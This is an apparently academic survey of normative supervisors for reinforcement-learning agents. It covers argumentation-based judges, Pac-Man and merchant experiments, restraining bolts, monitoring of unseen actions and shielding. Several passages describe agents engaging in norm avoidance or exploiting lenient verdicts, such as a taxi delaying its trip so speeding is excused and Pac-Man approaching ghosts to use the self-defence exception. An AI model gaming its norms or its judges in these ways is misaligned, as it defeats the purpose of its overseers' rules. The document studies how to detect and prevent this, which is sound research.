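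Alcaraz objects to the simpler design of letting each stakeholder vote, because a stakeholder with a highly relevant argument could not use it to change the others' verdicts. In the Norwegian variant, for instance, the permission that settles the matter needs one norm from the law and another from the manufacturer, so neither stakeholder could have based a vote on it. The smart speaker is only a worked example, and Liao and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often merging real stakeholders' norms would settle a conflict before the ranking is needed.

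### A judge that debates one norm at a time

Alcaraz adapted Jiminy to judge what an agent has already done, partly to protect privacy. Jiminy keeps every stakeholder's norms inside the device, where others may be able to read them, and a manufacturer may not want to disclose how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. Alcaraz's judge is needed only during training. Afterwards, the designers can remove the stakeholder models, which Alcaraz calls avatars, and reconnect them if investigators need to examine an accident.

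The argument at the centre of each debate is the norm itself, and the other arguments concern whether it applies in the present case. For each norm, the judge goes through four steps:

1. Each stakeholder's model produces the arguments about the norm that the current facts support.
2. The judge puts these arguments and their attacks into one framework.
3. It computes an extension, preferably the grounded one. If the norm is undecided, it uses a ranking of the stakeholders to remove some of the attacks and tries again.
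4. It returns −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park, and the norm against stopping on the road is under debate. The taxi company's model contributes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm by claiming an exception. The police model contributes the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks that exception. Nothing attacks the parking argument, so the exception fails, the norm stands and the judge returns −1. In a separate debate about the speed limit, the norm also stands, but the judge returns 0 because a stationary taxi isn't speeding.

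The judge uses the ranking when two arguments attack each other. If a stakeholder behind one argument outranks every stakeholder behind the other, the judge deletes the lower-ranked argument's attack. The conflict can remain if the same top-ranked stakeholder is behind both arguments, or if three arguments attack one another in a circle, which leaves no mutual attack to delete. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as "sceptically rejected" and records no violation.

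### Should an undecided norm count as rejected?

This default favours the agent when the arguments leave a case undecided. Suppose the care robot has entered the occupied room. The building's calendar lists the alarm as a test, but the alarm panel shows that no test is under way. The caretaker's model turns these facts into two arguments that attack each other. The ranking can't settle the conflict because both arguments come from the caretaker. "Test", "rescue" and "ban" all remain undecided, so the judge returns 0.

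In a criminal court, the benefit of the doubt protects people from unjust punishment. A robot in training doesn't need that protection, and the verdicts on its actions shape what it does later. If going through the room is a shortcut, the robot can learn to take it whenever the calendar and the panel conflict. The robot can benefit from this even when it isn't helping anyone, because the judge examines whether the ban applies, not why the robot went in.

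If the judge instead enforced every undecided norm, the robot could learn to stay outside during real emergencies whenever the evidence was mixed. Which error is worse depends on the norm. Leniency does little harm when the norm bans entering a storeroom, but if it bans giving a patient a drug, it would be safer to enforce it until the doubt is settled.

A designer could therefore set the default separately for each norm. The judge could also return a smaller penalty for undecided cases, which would fit the design because Alcaraz already lets norms carry different weights. Switching to preferred extensions would not avoid the choice. In the robot's case, one preferred extension contains the ban and the other contains "rescue", so someone still has to decide whether being in one is enough.

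The Pac-Man supervisor is just as lenient when two unranked rules block each other, but whoever writes its norm base can see there that a ranking is missing. In the judge, the tie may arise only under an unusual combination of facts, and an undecided norm gets the same 0 as good behaviour.

### What the taxi tests covered

Alcaraz tested the judge with a simulated taxi on a ten-by-ten grid. The taxi had to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. The two stakeholder models represented the taxi company and the police. The agent learned separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It kept the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chose the one with the highest expected reward.

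After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 points without violating a norm. The best possible compliant score was 79. The taxi lost two points because it was off duty in the morning and could not tell when the morning was about to end. In a second version with different rewards, it reached the best compliant score of 140.5, partly by waiting until evening, when the argument that its passenger was late could lift the speed limit. This is norm avoidance, where an agent brings about the conditions under which a norm no longer binds it.

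In a third version, there was a 10% chance of an override that kept the speed limit in force even when an exception applied. The taxi learned to slow down when this happened. In the last version, Alcaraz compared the standard agent with one that tolerated a single expected violation, and the tolerant agent cut across the pavement for a higher reward.

These results suggest that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but the debates were too simple to test the argumentation much. The pavement norm had no exceptions. The speeding norm had one exception, lateness, with one argument against it, and the stopping norm had one exception with two arguments against it. None of these frameworks contains a mutual attack or a circle, so the grounded extension settles every argument, and the tests never used the ranking of stakeholders or the default for undecided norms.

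An ordinary rule, such as "no speeding unless the passenger is late and no city rule excludes the exception", could have produced the same verdicts. To show what argumentation adds, a test would need stakeholders whose arguments conflict in ways that their designers hadn't already resolved.

### Justifying a whole plan

Jiminy and the judge both use argumentation on a single situation. *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, applies it to entire plans. The agent has several goals and norms, which may conflict, and must choose among sequences of actions that each achieve some of the goals.

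Each plan has its own argumentation framework, with one argument for carrying out the plan, one for each achievable goal and one for each norm that the plan brings into force. Goals that the plan doesn't achieve and norms that it violates attack the plan. Goals and norms that conflict attack each other, and the agent's preferences determine which of these attacks succeed. A plan is justified if at least one preferred extension contains it. In practice, this requires that each goal the plan misses and each norm it violates is defeated by a goal it achieves or a norm it complies with.

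The example is an employee who wants to go on strike, submit a report at the office and obtain a certificate. The strike rules out going to the office. Four norms may apply, depending on what the employee does:

- Using company funding creates a duty to attend a meeting.
- Taking a theory test creates a duty to attend an interview.
- Taking maternity leave brings a ban on going to the office.
- Taking maternity leave also brings a ban on attending the meeting.

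The employee cares more about the report than about the office ban, and more about the interview than about the meeting. Shams and colleagues compare four plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report | None | Not justified |
| B | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting | Justified, joint best |
| C | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting; stay away from the office | Justified |
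| D | Strike, certificate | Attend the meeting | Justified, joint best |

Plan B misses the meeting, so the duty to attend it attacks the plan. But the duty to attend the interview conflicts with the meeting and is more important, so it defeats that attack. In the same way, the report defeats the attack based on the missed strike. Plan C is also justified, but it violates two norms, while B and D violate one each. The stated preferences aren't enough to rank the plans, so the method counts goals and violations. Like the Pac-Man score, this count doesn't reflect how serious each violation is.

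Plan A violates no norms but still fails the test, because it gives up the certificate and nothing else in the plan justifies doing so. Rejecting the plan is reasonable advice for an employee who wants to get things done, but a supervisor that used this test as a filter would reject a fully compliant plan and allow three that violate norms. A "justified" plan here is one that is defensible in light of both goals and norms, which does not make it legitimate. To use the method for supervision, a designer would have to keep the agent's goals out of the debate or rank every norm above them.

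*Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) added time limits to the goals. Its example is a software agent that advises rescuers after an earthquake. The rescuers want to run a hospital, which needs water, and set up a camp for survivors. If they detect contamination, they must stop distributing water within two time units, but they must not stop distributing it within three time units of building a shelter.

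Whether these norms conflict depends on the timing. Suppose the rescuers finish the shelter at time 5. If they detect contamination at time 5, they must stop the water by time 7, but the ban lasts until time 8, so they will violate one of the norms. If they detect it at time 7, they have until time 9 and can wait for the ban to end. A supervisor that only compared the wording of the two norms would find a conflict in both cases.

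This kind of planning assumes that the agent knows what each action will do. In the model of Shams and colleagues, an action taken in a given state always leads to the same result, so the agent can list a plan's violations before carrying it out. If actions can have several outcomes, the same plan may violate a norm only some of the time, and the agent can't be certain which arguments belong in the framework.

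### Arguments that rest on uncertain facts

None of these systems lets an argument be uncertain. In Jiminy, the stakeholders share a set of observed facts, and no argument can defeat a fact. If the smart speaker wrongly detects a danger, no stakeholder can challenge the detection. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders could debate whether something counts as a danger, but they treat it as a plain fact to keep the example short. The outcome depends heavily on that fact, because without a danger the speaker would have nothing to report, and the same norms and ranking rules would lead it to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

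Alcaraz avoids the problem by judging only outcomes, so the stakeholder models don't need arguments about how likely an action was to cause harm. This works if the judge can observe the outcome, but a judge that can't tell whether the room was occupied is still uncertain after the robot has entered.

Probabilistic argumentation gives each uncertain argument a probability of being present. One common method considers every possible combination of arguments, computes the grounded extension for each, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations in which a given argument survives:

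P(x is accepted) = sum of P(W) over all combinations W whose grounded extension contains x

Suppose the robot is certain that the room is occupied and that an alarm is sounding, but "the alarm is a test" holds with probability 0.6. There are two combinations:

- With probability 0.6, "test" is present. The grounded extension is {test, ban}, so the prohibition stands.
- With probability 0.4, "test" is absent. The grounded extension is {rescue}, so the prohibition falls.

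There is therefore a 0.6 probability that the prohibition verdict is correct, and a 0.4 probability that the robot should enter to help. This doesn't mean that entering is 40% permitted, or that the robot should enter four times out of ten.

Now suppose the robot is only 90% sure that it hears an alarm, and that this doubt is independent of whether the alarm is a test. The exception overrides the ban only if there is an alarm and it isn't a test, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Being less sure of the alarm therefore weakens the exception, and the ban holds with probability 0.64.

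Independence is often a poor assumption. Suppose the robot finds a second argument that the alarm is a test, also with probability 0.6. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are absent is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probability of the ban rises to 0.84. But if one comes from the building's calendar and the other from a caretaker who has just read that calendar, either both are present or both are absent, and the probability should stay at 0.6. A supervisor that overlooked the shared source would wrongly use 0.84. The number of combinations to consider also doubles with each uncertain argument, so twenty arguments produce over a million.

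Probabilities help with disputed facts, but not with every conflict in a debate. The calendar and the alarm panel give conflicting information about whether a test is under way, and further evidence could show which is right. The household and the manufacturer, however, disagree about whether the speaker should protect privacy or collect data. That disagreement could remain even if they agreed on every fact about the recording, so a supervisor would need a ranking or some other way to choose between them.

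## Checking before the act and after it

The Jiminy adviser gives a smart speaker instructions before it acts, whereas Alcaraz's judge evaluates the taxi's move afterwards. Both compare arguments to find which norms apply, but the timing determines what information each system has and whether it can prevent a violation.

### What each check can do

Proactive checking takes the current state s and a candidate action a, and returns a verdict before the agent executes a. The supervisor can repeat this for every available action and withhold the ones that violate a norm. Retrospective checking takes a transition (s, a, s′), or a longer history of states and actions, and returns a verdict after the agent has acted. People can use that verdict to record the violation, punish the agent or train it, but they can't undo the act. A supervisor that checks the agent's whole history before approving its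 next action is still checking proactively.

Suppose a hospital robot has to push a trolley through a swing door, and somebody is standing behind the door one time in ten. A norm forbids hitting people. In a proactive check, the supervisor has to decide based on the risk, while in a retrospective check it can see whether the trolley hit anyone. But a robot that pushes through without looking hits nobody nine times out of ten, and a supervisor that considers only the outcome will find no violation in those cases. If the hospital wants to forbid the carelessness, it needs a norm against pushing through without looking, which a supervisor can check before or after the act.

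Only the proactive check can prevent the first collision. A retrospective check can at best make later collisions less likely, so training an agent with it is acceptable only where early violations do no harm. All the training runs in this section take place in simulation.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on how the check is used. If a proactive check wrongly blocks the robot, the trolley arrives late, and if it wrongly approves the push, somebody may get hurt, but either mistake affects only one decision. A wrong entry in a log of past violations is easier to correct because somebody can review it. In training, occasional random errors tend to average out over thousands of episodes, but if the judge makes the same error every time, the agent learns bad behavior that persists after the judge is removed.

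If a filter's facts and rules are correct and a compliant action exists, the filter can guarantee that the agent will not execute a violating one, however badly the agent was trained. This guarantee covers only the next step. Training can influence whole sequences of actions, but its mathematical guarantees apply to the best possible policy, which the agent may not have learned.

### One reasoner in both roles

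The same reasoner can do both jobs. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, took the Pac-Man supervisor, which had worked as a filter, and used it as a judge during training. The filter has to find every forbidden action, but the judge only has to look up whether the theory for state s forbids the action a that the agent chose:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the theory for s proves O(¬a), and 0 otherwise

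The new state s′ does not appear in this formula, so Neufeld's judge gives the same verdict before and after the act. It penalises Pac-Man for moving within reach of a scared ghost even if the ghost then moves away. Alcaraz's judge uses s′, so its verdict can depend on the act's actual outcome.

### Learning from verdicts

In what Neufeld calls norm-guided reinforcement learning, the agent learns two action values. Q_x(s, a) estimates future rewards from the task, and Q_N(s, a) estimates future penalties from the judge. The agent updates both after every step with the usual Q-learning rule.

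Over many episodes, this turns verdicts on past actions into a forecast the agent can consult before it acts. If a judge gave the hospital robot a penalty of 1 for each collision, the robot would learn that pushing through without looking has an expected penalty of 0.1, even though most pushes go unpunished.

The forecast also affects earlier decisions. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses private property. A filter stops the car only at the entrance, so it has to turn round and find another way. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, supposes that the road leading there is one-way, so the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A trained car can avoid this problem by preferring a compliant route from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation three moves after a turning gives that turning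 a normative value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, while a compliant route has a value of 0.

Neufeld tried two ways of combining an agent's two values for each action. One is a weighted sum, Q_x + w·Q_N. The other is a strict ordering, in which the agent keeps the actions with the highest Q_N and then picks the one with the highest Q_x. Under the strict ordering, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because making every penalty ten times larger would also make every policy's normative value ten times larger, and the policies would rank the same. With the weighted sum, the designer has to choose a large enough w instead of choosing a penalty.

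The tests used two mazes. The small one has 15 squares, one ghost and 11 food pellets, and the agents trained in it for 9,000 games. The large one is the two-ghost maze from the earlier experiments, and the agents trained in it for 300 games. The norm base required Pac-Man to be benevolent, which ruled out eating ghosts. Each row covers 1,000 test games.

| Maze | Trained on verdicts | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
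|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small | Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small | No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Large | No | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Large | Yes | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Large | No | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
| Large | Yes | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small maze, training the agent on verdicts preserved its score, which the filter alone had ruined, but the agent still committed 142 violations. Most of these must have been avoidable, since the same agent ate only one ghost with the filter on. Pac-Man ate that one by accident, hitting it just as he ate the power pellet.

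Neufeld concludes from the large maze that training prevents violations better than filtering, presumably because a trained agent learns to avoid places where ghosts can trap it. The difference between 34 and 43 ghosts is too small to establish that training is better. The evidence for combining the two methods is stronger, because the combination led to half as many violations as filtering alone and won about as many games.

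In the small maze, the strict ordering and the weighted sum produced the same policy. In the large maze, Pac-Man never left its starting position under the strict ordering, because it could not violate a norm there. An agent that puts norms strictly first will give up its task if doing anything seems to carry even a small risk of a violation.

Another test showed that an agent can fail to learn a norm even when the supervisor's verdicts are correct. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts. In the small maze, Pac-Man went back to eating its ghost as often as an agent with no norms. In the large one, it still avoided both colours and ate only 18 blue ghosts in 1,000 games. There, the agent estimated its values from a few features of the game, including the number of ghosts nearby regardless of colour, so it could not learn a rule about blue ghosts. After Neufeld gave it a separate feature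 for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. The filter did not have this problem because the supervisor gets each ghost's colour from its own facts.

### Counting violations

The 2022 judge gives every forbidden action the same penalty, which causes problems for contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld showed this with the merchant, who has to cross a dangerous area to leave home and must negotiate if bandits attack. In the dangerous area, fighting and surrendering its goods both count as non-compliant and receive a penalty of 1. The trained merchant fought because fighting let it keep its goods.

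The 2024 version adds a count of how many obligations each action leaves unfulfilled. Surrendering the goods violates one norm (being in the dangerous area), while fighting violates two. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N, which lead to the least non-compliance over time.
2. Among these, keep the actions with the fewest immediate violations.
3. Among these, pick the action with the highest Q_x.

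With this change, the merchant surrendered its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. A filter could have produced the same behavior, as it did in the earlier merchant test. Neufeld then changed the map so that a merchant who avoided the second dangerous area would later have to cross two others. The trained merchant entered the second area, accepting one violation to avoid two. A one-step filter would have blocked that move because a compliant move was available.

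How often an agent makes such a trade depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, a violation now carries a penalty of 1, while two violations ten and twelve steps later carry penalties of about 0.35 and 0.28, so the agent would prefer the two later violations. Q_N also counts non-compliant steps, not violated norms, so it penalizes one step that breaks three norms less than two steps that break one norm each. The violation count can correct this only when several actions tie exactly on Q_N. Exact ties are plausible in a small, predictable map, but less so where agents have to estimate values from random events.

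Because the learned values don't show which norm an action breaks, Neufeld proposes switching the supervisor back on whenever the agent picks an action with a positive violation count. The supervisor then reports the state, the norms, and how many violations each alternative would have caused.

### Restraining bolts and deadlines

All these judges assess a single step, so they can't enforce a duty to do something by a deadline. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan address this in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The original restraining bolt, by De Giacomo and colleagues, gives an agent extra rewards for satisfying formulas in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until".

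A computer can turn each formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a few states as events occur. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset once it has been at home. The automaton works like this:

- When the merchant is at home, the automaton starts waiting.
- If the merchant reaches the market, it stops waiting.
- If the sun sets while it is still waiting, it registers a violation and resets.

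During training, the agent's state consists of its ordinary state plus the current state of every automaton. The merchant can therefore learn to behave differently on the same square depending on whether it still has to reach the market.

The original method rewards compliance, which works badly for conditional norms. An agent satisfies a rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is not at a tree, so an agent that earns a reward r for every compliant step can collect more by making the episode last longer.

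Neufeld and colleagues work this out for a small map with a rock, a tree and a dangerous area. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each it delivers. It can take only the legal ore, or take the illegal wood as well. It can also stay in the dangerous area and make 15 useless attempts to escape, collecting a reward r each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, no value of r prevents both problems, because r must exceed about 103 for the merchant to leave the wood alone but be below about 60 for going to market to be worth more than stalling.

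Their normative restraining bolt penalises violations instead. Stalling then earns nothing, so the upper limit disappears. Any penalty above about 103 would make the legal delivery the best of these three options.

They demonstrated the method with three sets of norms, training the merchant for 5,000 episodes on each:

| Norms | Penalties and rewards | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked there, unload | −5 for being in danger, −120 for not unloading | It unloaded in the unavoidable area and avoided the second one |
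| Do not extract wood, except when carrying none | −100 for extracting wood, +100 when the exception applies | It extracted wood once |
| Having been at home, reach the market before sunset | −50 for missing the deadline | It took a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time |

The first case depends on the automaton resetting after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would already have received the penalty in the first dangerous area and would have had no reason to avoid the second area. In the second case, the reward exactly cancels the penalty, which has the same effect as a permission. A one-step filter can't handle the third case, because no single move before sunset violates the duty.

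Each result is a single route through a simple map. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, which gets harder when norms conflict because each penalty has to be large enough relative to all the others.

The ordered version avoids this guesswork. According to AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, each norm becomes a separate objective, the designers rank the norms, and an algorithm works out how large the penalties must be. The researchers prove that an agent with an optimal policy will then violate norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. Designers can also switch individual norms off and on again.

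In AIhub's example, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, and the deadline ranks higher. The merchant crosses one dangerous area because it can't leave the start otherwise. Later it could cross another to collect more resources, but it takes the safe path. A filter that checked one move at a time would have no reason to approve the first crossing, because waiting at the start breaks no norm until the deadline passes.

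### When the agent stops the norm from applying

An agent can also escape penalties through norm avoidance, by making sure that a norm doesn't apply. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks, which broke no rule but defeated the purpose of the lockdowns.

One set of Pac-Man norms can be exploited in the same way. It forbids eating ghosts but lets Pac-Man eat an orange ghost right next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man has an incentive to walk up to orange ghosts. A filter can't stop this because approaching the ghost and then eating it are both allowed.

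Alcaraz defines norm avoidance as acting, without a good excuse, against a norm that an exception has defeated. One excuse is that something outside the agent's control defeated the norm and left no compliant way to reach the goal. The other is that the agent defeated the norm while following an otherwise compliant path to a legitimate goal, and no other compliant path was available. Read literally, the formal definition requires both excuses, but according to the accompanying explanation, either is enough.

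To detect avoidance, the judge has to record more than violations. For each norm, C is −1 if the agent acts against it and 0 otherwise, while D is −1 if an exception has defeated the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

V = min(0, C − D)

If the agent speeds while the speed limit is in force, V = −1 − 0 = −1. If it speeds while an exception applies, V = −1 − (−1) = 0. A judge that reports only V therefore gives the same result for the second case as for obeying the limit.

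The agent also learns to predict when norms will be defeated. It counts as responsible for a defeat if it could have chosen another action with a better expected value for D, meaning one less likely to defeat the norm. Acting against a defeated norm is not a violation, but it still counts against the agent if the agent was responsible for the defeat. The taxi that waited until evening so that lateness would excuse its speeding would be responsible if setting off earlier would have kept the speed limit in force.

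Alcaraz proposes three ways for the agent to rank its aims:

- The basic version first minimises violations, then acts against norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- The "compliant" version adds two aims before reward: reaching the agent's goals, and then complying even with norms that something else defeated.
- The "opportunist" version is like the compliant one, but it also excuses an agent that defeated a norm on a legitimate path to another goal.

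The test worlds cover six situations, which vary in whether the agent or an outside event defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by defeating the norm. In one, an obstacle blocks the road, which lifts the ban on driving on the pavement. If there is no other route, all three versions allow the car to use the pavement because it did not cause the blockage. If there is a longer legal route, the basic version may still choose the pavement because it is faster, but the compliant version takes the detour, which also reaches the goal and respects the original norm.

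In another test, an agent in a smart grid may buy extra energy only if it has consumed less than it needs from a shared pool. The agent could deliberately consume slightly too little, then buy energy and store it. Under the basic ordering, this counts against the agent because it could have consumed the normal amount, so it does not buy the extra energy.

Under the opportunist version, someone who wanted a dog anyway has defeated the lockdown rule for a legitimate reason and can go for walks without avoiding the norm. The other two versions would still hold the owner responsible. But the opportunist version needs a list of the agent's legitimate goals, and a careless designer could include a goal that the agent can always use as an excuse.

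The six worlds are small and completely predictable. In a more random environment, the agent would have to estimate how each action affects the chance of an exception, and small errors could make it seem responsible for defeats it did not cause.

### Judging actions that the monitor did not see

A supervisor that judges actions afterwards needs to know what the agent did. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) consider monitors that see only some actions, such as a traffic authority that can afford speed cameras in only a few places. Other researchers had suggested adding more monitors or changing the norms to fit what the monitors can see. Criado and Such instead try to work out the missing actions from what the monitor knows about the world before and after those actions.

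In their example, three robots move among six offices, a to f. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies at the start of the move. The monitor has the starting positions (robot 1 in a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e), but its cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first round, the cameras record robot 1 moving from a to b but not the other two moves. In the second round, they record robot 3 moving from a to b.

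The second sighting shows that robot 3 must have been in office a by the end of the first round. It started in e, so it must have moved from e to a. Office a was occupied at the start of that move, so robot 3 broke the norm. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can determine exactly which action the robot took.

Robot 2 could have gone from d to either a or e. The monitor can't determine which, but both offices were occupied, so robot 2 broke the norm either way. This is a discovered violation, and the monitor can put robot 2 under closer surveillance or stop it without identifying the office it entered. If the system has to identify a specific offence, Criado and Such suggest applying the presumption of innocence and assuming the least serious one.

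Full reconstruction, one of two procedures proposed for this kind of reasoning, searches for every combination of unseen actions that fits the known facts and accepts only actions that appear in all of them. The example has two such combinations. Robot 3 moves from e to a in both, so the monitor accepts that move. Robot 2's move differs, so the procedure leaves it undetermined. The number of combinations grows exponentially, which makes the search impractical for many real problems.

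Approximate reconstruction lists the possible actions of each unseen agent separately. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor accepts that the agent took it. If an agent has several and all of them are forbidden, the monitor records a discovered violation. This is much faster but can miss conclusions that depend on which actions are possible together. However, only the approximate procedure looks for discovered violations, so in the robot example it catches both offenders, while the slower procedure catches one.

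Criado and Such report that reconstructing unseen actions significantly increased how many violations and fulfilments their monitor detected. They designed both procedures to avoid false accusations, but this requires an accurate model of the world. Actions must have predictable effects, only the agents' actions may change the state, and the model must include every action that the agents can take. In the example, robots can only move. If robot 2 could also have waited in d, the monitor could not have inferred a violation.

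Partial observation also affects prohibitions and obligations differently. One sighting of a forbidden action proves that an agent broke a prohibition. To prove that the agent obeyed, the monitor has to know every action that the agents took in that step, because it might have missed the forbidden one. With an obligation, one sighting proves that the agent complied, but the monitor can't prove a failure unless it has seen or reconstructed every action. For example, a camera at one of two doors can prove that a guard entered the building, but not that the guard stayed out. When the monitor can't prove either compliance or violation, it records the result as unknown.

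### The same act for different reasons

Even a complete record of events may not show why a violation occurred. Criado and Such point out that their monitor detects violations but does not determine who is responsible for them. For example, a driver may start overtaking legally and then have to exceed the speed limit to finish the manoeuvre. The monitor would record a violation, but whether the driver is to blame depends on whether the problem was foreseeable.

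Suppose a camera shows someone cycling across a square where cycling is banned. She may be breaking the rule to save time, or she may be a paramedic, whom the rule exempts. She may be engaging in civil disobedience, openly breaking a rule she considers unjust in order to get it changed. Or she may be trolling, breaking the rule because she enjoys annoying the guard. The footage could be identical in all four cases.

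The exemption is the easiest to establish, because it depends on facts that others can check, such as whether the cyclist is on an emergency call. A supervisor that has those facts can treat the ride as permitted, but one that lacks them will record a violation if it treats missing evidence of an exception as a sign that there is none.

The other three cases are all violations and differ mainly in the cyclist's aims, which behaviour can hint at. A protester usually wants people to know about the protest and may accept the fine, while someone in a hurry would rather not be seen. A troll may lose interest if the guard stops reacting, but the guard can only notice this over several encounters. None of these clues is conclusive, since a troll can carry a protest sign and a sincere protester may give up when nobody pays attention.

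## Planning around violations that lie ahead

A supervisor has to plan ahead because a filter that checks one action at a time can approve an action that leaves the agent with only norm-violating options. In Pac-Man, for example, this happens when the agent is trapped in a corridor between two scared ghosts. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this limitation in Neufeld's supervisor, which blocks violating actions but ignores violations that later actions may bring.

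### A permitted step into a dead end

Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample to the laboratory. It must not stand still in a fire escape route, and it must not enter the ward during the rest hour. At a junction it can take a narrow corridor, with an action value of 10, or a wide one, with a value of 8. The narrow corridor is a fire escape route, and one time in five a bed blocks its far end. If that happens, the robot can't turn back, because the door behind it opens only one way. It can wait for someone to move the bed, which violates the first norm, or cut through the ward, which violates the second.

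At the junction, neither action violates anything, so the filter allows both, and the agent picks the narrow corridor because its action value is 10 and the other's is 8. Over 100 trips, it will get stuck about 20 times. Once it is stuck, the supervisor can only pick the lesser evil. The action values don't help either, because they include the time the robot loses behind the bed but not the violation.

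### States from which the agent can keep complying

The supervisor could have blocked the narrow corridor if it had known from which states the agent can go on complying for ever, whatever happens. Let W be the set of these states. A state belongs to W if it has at least one permitted action whose possible successors all belong to W. This definition is circular, so the supervisor starts with all the states and repeatedly deletes the ones that fail the test:

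W₀ = S

Wᵢ₊₁ = { s in Wᵢ : some action permitted in s can lead only to states in Wᵢ }

The procedure stops when a round deletes nothing, which always happens eventually if the number of states is finite. The hospital example has five states: the junction, the narrow corridor with a clear exit, the narrow corridor with a blocked exit, the wide corridor, and the laboratory, where the robot may stay indefinitely.

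1. In the first round, the blocked corridor has no permitted action, so the supervisor deletes it.
2. In the second round, the narrow corridor is no longer a safe choice, because it can lead to the deleted state. The junction still has the wide corridor, so it stays, and the procedure ends.

The improved filter passes an action only if the norms permit it now and all its possible successors are in W. At the junction, it passes only the wide corridor. If cleaners had closed the wide corridor, the second round would have deleted the junction too, and the third would have deleted any state from which the robot can only go to the junction. The deletions work backwards from the dead end to the last place where the agent still had a way out. For duties with deadlines, the state must also record which duties the agent has yet to fulfil, as it does with restraining bolts.

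Researchers in safe reinforcement learning call W the "winning region" of a game between the agent and its environment, and call a filter that keeps the agent inside it a "shield". The example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) is a game with 602 states, most of them winning, and the shield intervenes only when an action would lead to one of the few that are not. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that such a shield blocks no more actions than necessary because W includes every state from which some strategy can guarantee compliance.

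That guarantee helps only an agent that starts inside W. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls it "hopeless" to ensure safe behaviour from the other states and excludes them. A normative supervisor can't exclude them, because an agent already behind the bed must still be able to choose the lesser violation. The supervisor therefore needs both W and the contrary-to-duty obligations that apply outside it.

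### Worst case, probability and expected cost

W does not depend on how likely a bad outcome is. If a bed could block the wide corridor and trap the robot there too, even once in a million trips, the second round would delete the junction, and the filter would reject every route to the laboratory.

A designer can instead limit the probability of a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) builds shields that block actions according to their risk, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how strict they are. An action's risk depends partly on what the agent does afterwards. A supervisor can assume the agent will then make the safest choices or, more cautiously, the riskiest ones.

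Small risks add up. If each trip carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The other option is to minimise the expected cost of violations, which is the probability of each violation multiplied by a weight for its gravity. Suppose a robot stuck in the narrow corridor always waits, and blocking the fire route has a weight of 1. In the wide corridor, the robot has a 0.1% chance of knocking over a visitor, with a weight of 1,000. The three criteria then give three different answers:

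| Criterion | Narrow corridor | Wide corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No possible violation | Blocked | Blocked |
| At most a 1% chance of a violation | Blocked (20%) | Permitted (0.1%) |
| Lowest expected cost | Chosen (0.2 × 1 = 0.2) | Rejected (0.001 × 1,000 = 1) |

Under a limit on the probability of a violation, a blocked fire route counts the same as an injured visitor. Minimizing expected cost allows them different weights and always leaves the agent an action to choose, but someone has to set those weights. Neufeld and Alcaraz both use a form of expected cost when they train agents to estimate future violations.

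### Fixing a policy for the next few steps

Adam and Eiter start with a trained agent that has just violated a norm, typically one introduced after training. Retraining takes time, and the agent has to keep working in the meantime, so they compute a "policy fix", a replacement policy that departs from the learned one to avoid further violations.

For a maintenance norm Φ and a current time t, each candidate policy π′ has a worst-case penalty:

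cost(π′) = the maximum, over all courses of events possible under π′, of the sum of p(Φ, s, t′) for all t′ > t

Here p(Φ, s, t′) is the penalty for violating Φ in state s at time t′. The fix is the policy with the lowest cost. If several policies tie, Adam and Eiter prefer the one closest to the ranking of actions in the agent's Q-table. They call a fix with zero cost "strict".

A "utility-based" fix aims to maximise expected reward minus the penalty for violations, so a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. Adam and Eiter use this version in all their experiments because an agent that insisted on a strict fix could get stuck when none exists. In their two test games, they set the penalties higher than the rewards for individual actions.

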